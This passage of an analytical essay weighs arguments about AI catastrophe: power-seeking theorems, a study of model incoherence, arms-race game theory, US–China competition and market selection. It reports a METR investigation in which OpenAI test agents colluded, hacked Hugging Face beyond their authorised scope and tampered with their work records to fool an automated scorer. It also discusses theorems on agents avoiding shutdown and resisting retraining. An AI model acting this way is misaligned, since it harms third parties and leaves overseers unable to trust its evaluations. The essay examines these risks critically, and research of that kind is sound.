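Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational superintelligence, called Sia, would do if nobody knew anything about its desires. He represents its desires by assigning a number to each complete way the world could turn out. The numbers are random, no outcome is favoured in advance, and knowing one number reveals nothing about the others. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely the act makes each outcome.

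In a one-off decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, some acts can be slightly more likely to be chosen than others. Suppose that one act is certain to produce a single outcome and another could equally well produce any of four. The expected utility of the certain act is one random number, while that of the uncertain act is an average of four. The average varies less, and if the numbers follow a bell curve, its standard deviation is half as large. The certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, the chances of being chosen are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

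Gallow also finds that Sia would be biased towards keeping its current desires and towards acts that leave it more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources. Self-improvement might even leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what a smarter version of itself would choose. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe.

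This result depends heavily on the assumption that desires are random. A mind that assigns an independent random value to every possible world might love a world with 1,000 paperclips and hate one with 1,001. The goals that companies train for are more orderly, since more profit is better than less, and money and computers help to make it. Gallow makes a good case that power-seeking doesn't follow from intelligence alone. Bostrom's defenders can still argue that it follows from the kinds of goals people give to machines, but they would need evidence about training, and Gallow himself calls for more empirical work.

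Philosophers also dispute whether a rational agent would protect its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that it need not, because an agent doesn't fail to do what its goals require just by giving one up. If they are right, rationality alone would not make an AI resist retraining, although its training still might.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

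Several researchers have tried to formalize the argument mathematically. Most of their theorems build on a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad (2026) examines in detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In the model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The model defines power as how well placed the agent is to collect later rewards.

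Suppose, for example, that an agent can end up in one of three states. One is being shut down, and the other two require it to stay on. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and one of the other states gets it in four, so most assignments favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If one option leads to all the states another leads to, or to an equivalent set, plus some others, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They also conjecture that agents that care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

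Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will seek power, and that many agents will seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Only the last, which is a much stronger claim, leads to catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that it extends to harming others.

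Thorstad also alters the model by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and there are two states outside it, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve, so going there is optimal under most rewards. If the theorem predicts behaviour, engineers could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. But it seems right that a sensible agent would regard one kind of sheep-counting as much like another. In that case, counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour, the result about shutdown loses its force too, and the theorem is left as a fact about possible rewards. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had already objected that such theorems assume almost nothing about designers, who choose rewards deliberately rather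 than at random.

Thorstad's other complaint is that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a good answer in conversation doesn't show that a system will act on the same reasons when it has a task to finish. METR (2025) found that models that cheated in its tests did so despite being aware that this went against users' intentions.

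### Machines imagined as companies

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang also challenged the premise in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a 2017 BuzzFeed News essay. Chiang begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. He points out that technology companies already behave this way, or would like to, growing as fast as they can, crushing their competitors and disregarding the damage. He argues that superintelligence is such a vague idea that people could just as easily picture a benevolent genie, or a mathematician absorbed in theorems that nobody else can follow, but Silicon Valley pictured unrestrained capitalism. The strawberry machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. In Chiang's view, corporations lack it too, although many of the people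 inside them have it.

Where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the ring because experiments support it. Origins do matter when an idea has little else in its favour. If people find the strawberry machine believable mainly because they have watched companies behave that way, they would find it just as believable if it were false, so its plausibility to them is weak evidence. That is a reason to distrust the picture, but not to reject arguments that don't depend on it. Turner's theorem contains no assumption about firms or markets. Gallow and Thorstad found weaknesses in the case for power-seeking by checking its steps, and those weaknesses would be there whoever had proposed it.

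Chiang's comparison can also support the worry. Companies sometimes keep pursuing a metric even when no one inside would defend the result. AI developers train their systems by rewarding measured success, so that training could make a system resemble a ruthless company, even if its developers had imagined something kinder.

A broader form of Chiang's charge is anthropomorphism, or treating non-human things as if they were human. Bareis and colleagues found that human-like descriptions of AI prevail in the papers they reviewed. Yet Bostrom uses the orthogonality thesis to warn against anthropomorphism, since a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. Gallow applies the same warning to Bostrom's side, where some people argue that a superintelligence would gather resources humans don't bother with because its costs would be lower. A cost is something an agent doesn't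 want, so the argument relies on a guess about the desires of an alien mind. Anthropomorphism can also be falsely reassuring, as when someone expects a system that talks kindly to be kind.

### Coherent pursuit or a hot mess

Gallow and Turner study ideal agents, and real AI systems may behave quite differently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether capable models fail by consistently aiming at the wrong thing or by being inconsistent. They generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, the error in its average answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average. They measured incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

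On a question with four possible answers, a model that picks the same wrong answer every time scores 0. A model that is right 40 per cent of the time and spreads its other choices evenly over the wrong answers scores 0.6 if we measure error by squared distance, one of the methods used in the study.

The study covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Chinese Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. Across these tasks, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which explains some of this, but the pattern also appeared when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or software repair. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent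 than smaller ones on easy questions. They tended to be less coherent on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy.

In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently. The researchers expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

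Their measure supports a weaker conclusion. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time, with its few errors spread evenly, would score about 0.97 on the four-answer question, although it is far more reliable than the model that scores 0.6. So the score can rise even as behaviour becomes steadier. Varied behaviour also doesn't rule out a fixed goal. A burglar who tries the door on Monday and a window on Tuesday wants the same thing on both days. The researchers were also able to reduce the inconsistency by averaging several of o4-mini's answers. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, though they note that an agent acting in the world often can't go back and try again.

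They raise the most important limit themselves. They believe that their tasks rewarded roughly what people wanted. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that the resulting errors would come to dominate as models improve and make fewer errors of other kinds.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack that got deep into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that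 hosts AI models and datasets. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident.

METR found that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to look for clues about how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's early account, relayed by the technology news site The Decoder, was that they had broken in to steal solutions to the test. But METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of the tasks. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they had concluded that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could simply have handed in their answers.

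METR had an AI model analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classed 97 of them as wanting the scorer's code, information about the scorer or direct access to it. It classed 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, 66 as wanting infrastructure or credentials that they could share, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

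The agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Such thoughts very rarely stopped them, which makes Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o less reassuring. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators' short summary, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When they tampered with the records of their own work, they were trying to fool the scorer.

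The agents did more than swap tips. One handed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget, and the second agent went on to organise the work of hundreds. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own test because the results would help the rest, and METR saw no sign of agents leaving the work to others. But one agent that had promised to run such an experiment tried to put it off for two hours, until another argued that its own score was already lost. A different agent cancelled its experiment to protect its chances. The 1,200 were also a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Still, of the 533 that had been in contact for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it.

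The exact numbers make these findings look more certain than they are. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR did not have time to check the motive labels closely. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

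Even so, the incident fits the worry about wrong rewards better than it fits the picture of an industrial accident. Much of what the agents did was mistaken or useless, and some of them believed for no clear reason that Hugging Face might be running part of the test. Yet they worked fairly steadily towards a passing score for days.

### Which of the four claims have evidence

It is now hard to deny that AI systems can have goals in the behavioural sense. When one approach failed, the agents tried another to reach the same goal, and they kept doing this after recognising that nobody had authorised it. AI systems can have goals in this sense without being conscious or wanting things as people do.

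One well-documented case supports the assumption that AI systems will cooperate with one another. The agents cooperated without being told to, but they ran mostly on a single model and faced the same obstacle, so cooperation usually helped them all. We don't know what they would have done if their tasks had conflicted. *AI 2027* makes a much stronger assumption, that its systems will keep cooperating across generations of models and through years of change.

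The agents sought credentials and access because these might help them pass the test, which is a clear case of an instrumental goal. In Thorstad's terms, this is evidence that agents will seek power, but not that they will seek enough of it to disempower humanity. METR describes no attempt to gain control over people, and such control is of little use to an agent whose only goal is to pass a test.

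The claim that AI systems will have stable, long-term goals is still an inference. The test gave the agents their aim, and nobody has shown that they would have kept it afterward. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable's patience depends on caring about results well beyond its current task. Developers might produce systems with such goals unintentionally, because customers value an agent that can work on a project for months more than one that needs new instructions every hour.

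## Competition: races and market selection

Scenario writers often use competition to explain reckless decisions. For example, a developer might build an AI with long-term goals, even if its own staff thought this dangerous, because they expected a rival to build one anyway. But "competition" covers two different premises. The racing premise is that rival developers and governments must race, because any that slow down give the others a decisive lead. The selection premise is that organisations that keep humans in charge lose out to those that don't, until few with humans in charge are left.

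The racing premise and the selection premise could each hold without the other. If the United States and China agreed to stop racing, American insurers could still undercut one another by handing decisions to the AI they already have. And if each country had only one AI developer, the two could still race, with no domestic market to drive cautious developers out of business. The race ending of *AI 2027* relies on the racing premise, since fear of the Chinese rival keeps Agent-4 running. The gradual disempowerment scenario relies mainly on the selection premise.

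### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

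A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when μ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

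s = μ / (e × n),

and if μ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety. With μ = 1, two bitter enemies choose s = 0.5 and face a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Five bitter enemies face an 80 per cent chance.

The model has separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster under all three formulas when μ = 2.

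| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing the teams' strength makes this race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When all the teams know one another's strength, the strongest always wins, but the smaller its lead over the second, the fewer precautions it can take. The last column probably comes closest to the real AI industry, where companies publish test scores and hire one another's staff.

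The model supports the claim that the danger rises with enmity between teams and the rewards of cutting corners, and usually with the number of teams. It doesn't prove that rivals must race, because it assumes a prize for finishing first and gives the teams no way to make an agreement. It also assumes that precautions never help a team win, although real customers might prefer a safer product and real courts might punish recklessness. Even with these assumptions, every team chooses complete safety under some conditions.

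### When a race is a trap

A simpler game shows how much depends on what rivals believe. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. If there is no catastrophe, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. These numbers are invented. The table shows what one country can expect on average.

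| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | 1 × (1 − p) |
| It races | 4 × (1 − p) | 2 × (1 − p) |

Holding back is the best reply to a rival that holds back when p is at least 0.25. If the rival races, however, the payoff from racing is always twice the payoff from holding back, no matter how likely the catastrophe is.

If p is 0.1, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and expect 1.8 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in one. If p is 0.4, mutual racing is still stable, though each country expects only 1.2, but mutual restraint is stable too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will catch a stag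 only if none of them runs off after a hare. Each country prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too.

The greater the danger, p, the less confident a country needs to be that its rival will hold back. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is at least (1 − p)/(3p). This threshold is 78 per cent when p is 0.3, 50 per cent when p is 0.4 and 33 per cent when p is 0.5. Both countries have to see the danger, though. A country that puts p at 0.1 will race regardless, and a rival that knows this will race too, even if it puts p at 0.5.

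In this game, catastrophe is only slightly worse than coming second. If catastrophe were worth −20, a country would do best to show restraint if its rival did, once p reached about 4 per cent. If its rival raced, it would still do best to race, because one racer is as dangerous as two and dropping out would give up the prize without making anyone safer. Dropping out could be worthwhile if a second racer added enough danger. With the original payoffs and a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe from one racer, the risk from two would have to exceed 60 per cent.

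People also disagree about how much the winner would gain. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that being first to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would bring such an advantage that each side would launch an unsafe system to stop the other from launching first. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, a government would have reason to hold back only if the danger were at least 70 per cent, even if its rival were certain to hold back. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that others quickly copy whatever the leader learns. If racing alone were worth only 3.5, a danger of 14 per cent would be enough. So a government has more reason to race if it expects the winner to take all than if it expects a long contest between imitators.

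Incentives may not explain most of the racing. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, grants that some people at AI companies think others will build superintelligence regardless, so they might as well get rich. But it gives more weight to optimism and habit, and suggests that many executives don't really feel what they say about the danger. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe between 10 and 25 per cent and added that this left a 75 to 90 per cent chance that everything would go fine. With the original payoffs, someone with that estimate would have no reason to stop even if every rival did. With catastrophe at −20, they would have a strong reason to stop as soon as they could trust their rivals. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the psychology, persuading executives to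 take their own estimates seriously could help bring about a joint halt, which the racing premise treats as impossible.

### Technologies that people held back

People sometimes seem to give up valuable technologies that others could still develop, which suggests that competition doesn't always force them to build whatever is useful. *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, lists apparent examples, including human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos and geoengineering. Countries have mostly avoided altering embryos, even though no treaty obliges all of them to hold back and the technology might one day give them an advantage. After the biophysicist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

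Prestige races can end too. In 1971 Congress cut off funding for an American supersonic airliner, even though the Soviet Union and a joint British-French project were already flying theirs. Only fourteen Concordes entered airline service, and the United States lost very little by dropping out.

The military record is more mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme enormously. The United States did not restart its programme, partly because it had nuclear weapons and partly because it didn't know how much the Soviet Union was doing. The hydrogen bomb is the best example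 in support of the racing premise. In 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised against developing it, but a few months later President Truman ordered the work to continue, largely because he feared that the Soviet Union would build one first.

These cases disprove the idea that people build every useful technology they can. They are weaker evidence about AI, because nobody has a full list of the technologies people could have built, and the best-known examples of restraint involve things that disgusted the public or turned out to have little value. AI, by contrast, earns money at almost every step towards the dangerous versions, and the leading powers have usually built weapons that seemed likely to decide a war.

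### Why arms control is rare

Rival states could save the cost of an arms race by agreeing to limit their weapons and letting inspectors check for cheating, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the obstacle is what else the inspectors would see, rather than fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation. For example, a visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles may also reveal how best to attack it. An agreement has to make each side transparent enough to reassure the other but not so transparent that the other can exploit what it learns, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

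Their model shows how good the monitoring has to be. In each period, a state can pay k to arm in secret, with a chance λ of succeeding. Success is obvious to everyone. If the attempt fails, the other side still detects it with probability τ. Let S be what the state loses if its cheating ends the deal, and G what it gains by becoming armed. Leaving out the discount for later payoffs, the state will keep its word if

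[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

If S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the other side must detect a third of failed attempts when cheating succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and 88 per cent of them when it succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The faster a state can arm, the more closely others need to watch it, and closer monitoring risks exposing more of its secrets.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States was therefore never sure that the programmes had ended, and it invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections and Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its weaknesses.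 The great powers did limit large warships, because spies could count them without permission. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. They agreed to inspections in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles only after both came to see the risk to their secrets as mild.

The three cases were not a random sample, and the basic model treats a state as one rational actor, leaving out domestic groups such as hawks and weapons manufacturers. But the theory explains more than distrust does, because it also accounts for which agreements succeeded. It also makes racing look less inevitable, since better ways to check compliance without exposing secrets could allow agreements that are impossible now.

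On this theory, AI is a hard case. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because ships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. Satellites can see a big data centre, as they can a warship, but an inspector can't tell from outside whether its chips are training a medical model or a military one. Finding out could expose the developer's most valuable secrets. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly, and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian uses. Anthropic is a little more hopeful. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company has suggested the agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for a global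 slowdown, provided that all the leading developers took part and could prove that they had slowed. Those agreements are an encouraging precedent for inspections, but inspectors can count missiles leaving a factory and can't track software that way.

### What China's government is pursuing

In the two-country game, a wrong belief about the rival can cause a race neither side wanted. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks something like this is happening between the United States and China, and calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, traces how the story spread after China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan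 Project" and that his company needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put the country behind China. Opponents of a Californian bill requiring safety tests used the same argument in 2024.

A story can be true even if companies profit from it, so the evidence about China matters more. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its goals are to spread AI through industry, support the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power,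 which a national AGI project would probably require. Its top planning agency compares AI to steam engines and electricity, technologies that a country can benefit from without being first.

This is fairly good evidence that China's government isn't running the project that American officials fear. It is weaker evidence about the future, or about Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. They spend far less on it than American companies do, but that may be because they lack money and advanced chips. If so, they might speed up if they got more of both. China's government could also change its mind, and American talk of "global dominance" gives it a reason to. A Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in 2025 said this phrase, from the American AI Action Plan, made it much harder for people in China to argue for safety rules. Ferguson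 (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an arms-control agreement between the two countries in June 2026, though Transformer notes that they were considering official talks about AI.

A weaker version of the racing premise still holds. If Chinese models follow 6 to 12 months behind American ones, a two-year American pause could give China the lead even if nobody in Beijing had decided to race. That depends on whether Chinese developers could keep up their pace without new American methods to copy. If they rely heavily on copying, as Lawfare's description of leaky knowledge suggests, they would slow down when the Americans did.

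### Anthropic's six-week delay

Several developers slowed down for safety in 2026, so observers can begin to check whether doing so puts them at a competitive disadvantage. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that fully addressing the risks now meant slowing AI's improvement as well as investing in prevention. Anthropic had already made some temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that were predictable, verifiable and common to all the leading companies.

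On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* announced a longer delay. Anthropic had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted this. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (passage quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones.

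Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. The rise counts slightly against the racing premise, but one morning's share price is poor evidence, and customers or staff could take months to leave. Amodei argues that caution can help a company compete. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but points out that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same.

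The delay may also have been too small to test the premise properly. In the AI Futures Project's model (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continued during the six weeks. If the 14-day wait lasted throughout the period of rapid improvement, it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five.

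These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, built by people who want a much longer pause. But a six-week delay at one company can clearly set back its progress by much less than six weeks, so Anthropic's experience is little evidence of what would happen to a company that stopped for a year. Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland agrees that the American lead is too short for the many years of slowdown he thinks necessary, but concludes that the United States should pause and seek an international agreement, such as the proposed US–China deal called Plan A. Both take competition from China seriously, but they disagree about whether a deal could end it.

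### Whether markets remove the cautious

The selection premise can hold even if no one wants to win a race. Kulveit and colleagues expect markets to displace firms that insist on human oversight, and give several reasons why the pressure would be strong. AI makes decisions faster and is cheaper, because a company can copy it for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers of humans also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions, and AI has few comparable costs. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop training for it, so humans become less competitive even before the AI is ready.

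The computer scientist Andrew Critch told an earlier version of this story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies begin to automate their management, and those that do outperform the rest. They trade increasingly with one another, in an economy too fast and complicated for people to follow. Regulators can't show that anything is wrong, and shareholders are getting richer. The companies eventually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinkable water and breathable air. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that the outcome hardly depends on which companies take part, since a company that refuses to automate loses its customers to another.

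Economists have found over decades of research that markets do not select very strictly for efficiency. Chad Syverson reported in *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), a review of the evidence, that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found even wider gaps in China and India. They calculated in 2009 that if labour and capital were allocated among plants as efficiently as in the United States, manufacturing productivity would rise by 30 to 50 per cent in China and 40 to 60 per cent in India. Klenow and others later attributed part of these potential gains to errors in the data, about a fifth in India's case. Even allowing for those errors, many plants survive for years despite being very inefficient.

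Individual plants change places in the productivity ranking, so the gaps between them don't show that a plant can safely stay behind. Syverson reports that about 60 to 80 per cent of a plant's productivity advantage or disadvantage carries over from one year to the next. At 70 per cent, only a sixth of the gap remains after five years. Some lagging plants shut down, but others catch up, often by copying better methods. Copying matters for the selection premise because a firm that survives by handing its decisions to AI has still removed its humans from control.

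The speed of selection also depends on how easily customers can switch. Syverson studied ready-mixed concrete, which sets too quickly to travel far, and found smaller productivity gaps between plants and higher average productivity in places with many plants close together. Software and online services are more like those crowded markets than isolated ones, so evidence from factories may understate the speed of selection in an AI economy.

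A rough calculation shows how much the speed could vary. Suppose human-run firms start with 90 per cent of a market and the other firms grow faster by a fixed percentage every year. The table shows how long the human-run firms would take to fall to 10 per cent.

| Growth advantage of firms without humans in charge | Time for human-run firms to fall from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | 222 years |
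| 10% a year | 46 years |
| 50% a year | 11 years |
| 100% a year | 6 years |

Governments would have generations to respond at the slow end, but at the fast end a legislature might pass its first law on the subject after most of the market had changed hands. Kulveit and colleagues can reasonably argue that AI would push economies towards the fast end. Good firms grow slowly today partly because good management is scarce and hard to copy. If a company could copy its best manager a thousand times overnight, it could expand much faster than any company in Syverson's data.

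But using AI could give a company a large advantage even if removing human control would add little to it. A company could automate nearly all its work and keep a board that sets its aims and can stop the machines. Its only disadvantage against companies without such a board would be the cost of the board and the delays it caused. Where that disadvantage is large, a rule that binds every competitor can remove it. Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s, but airlines with two pilots in the cockpit haven't lost business to airlines with none, because regulators require all of them to carry pilots. Such a rule is harder to apply to every competitor when some are abroad.

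*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that a few dozen people would control the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI systems were truthful, these people would know that they were about to lose control, and it isn't obvious why they would keep competing until they did. They would also interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. In the two-country game, if we leave out the danger, a country that races while its rival holds back gains an extra 1 in that round, but gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round if its rival then stops cooperating. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing if the chance of another round is at least a half. This reasoning fails if winning one round ends the game, as the Lowy Institute's article supposes, but companies compete in markets over many rounds.

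*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a world where the objection would be much weaker. That world has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI for different customers. People who worry about losing control use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so they own less and less of the economy. Many of the rest adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, and prefer AI systems that play down the risk. A few dozen leaders could no longer stop the process by agreeing among themselves.

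## State capacity: what governments can and cannot do

A rule that binds every competitor could ease both racing and market selection, but only if a government can enforce it. Catastrophe scenarios make opposite assumptions about whether governments can. In Nielsen's misuse story, the state is absent or slow, and a cultist obtains a virus before officials have learned to screen orders for viral sequences. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American government is strong enough to put a committee in charge of OpenBrain, but fear of China leaves the committee little choice. After the coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, a handful of people with obedient AI can run a country.

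These assumptions can all be true, because the same government may be good at one task and bad at another. A scenario is inconsistent only if it requires a government to be both good and bad at the same task.

### Despotic and infrastructural power

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power in his 1984 article *The Autonomous Power of the State*. Despotic power is what rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole country. A Chinese emperor could have almost any subject executed but had no way of knowing what most of them earned. A modern democracy can't jail a critic on a whim, but it deducts income tax from most people's wages before they are paid.

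State capacity is roughly infrastructural power. Coup plotters would add despotic power to a system of records, police and tax offices that other people built.

*The Secular Decline of the American State* (Sitaraman, 2025) divides a state's strength into four abilities: deciding by reason and law instead of favouritism, delivering services, stopping private actors from doing harm, and adapting as conditions change. Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues that the United States has been losing all four since about the time of the moon landings, under presidents of both parties. Part of the reason is that institutions are easier to break than to build. An administration can dismiss experts quickly, but its successor can't quickly replace their decades of specialised experience.

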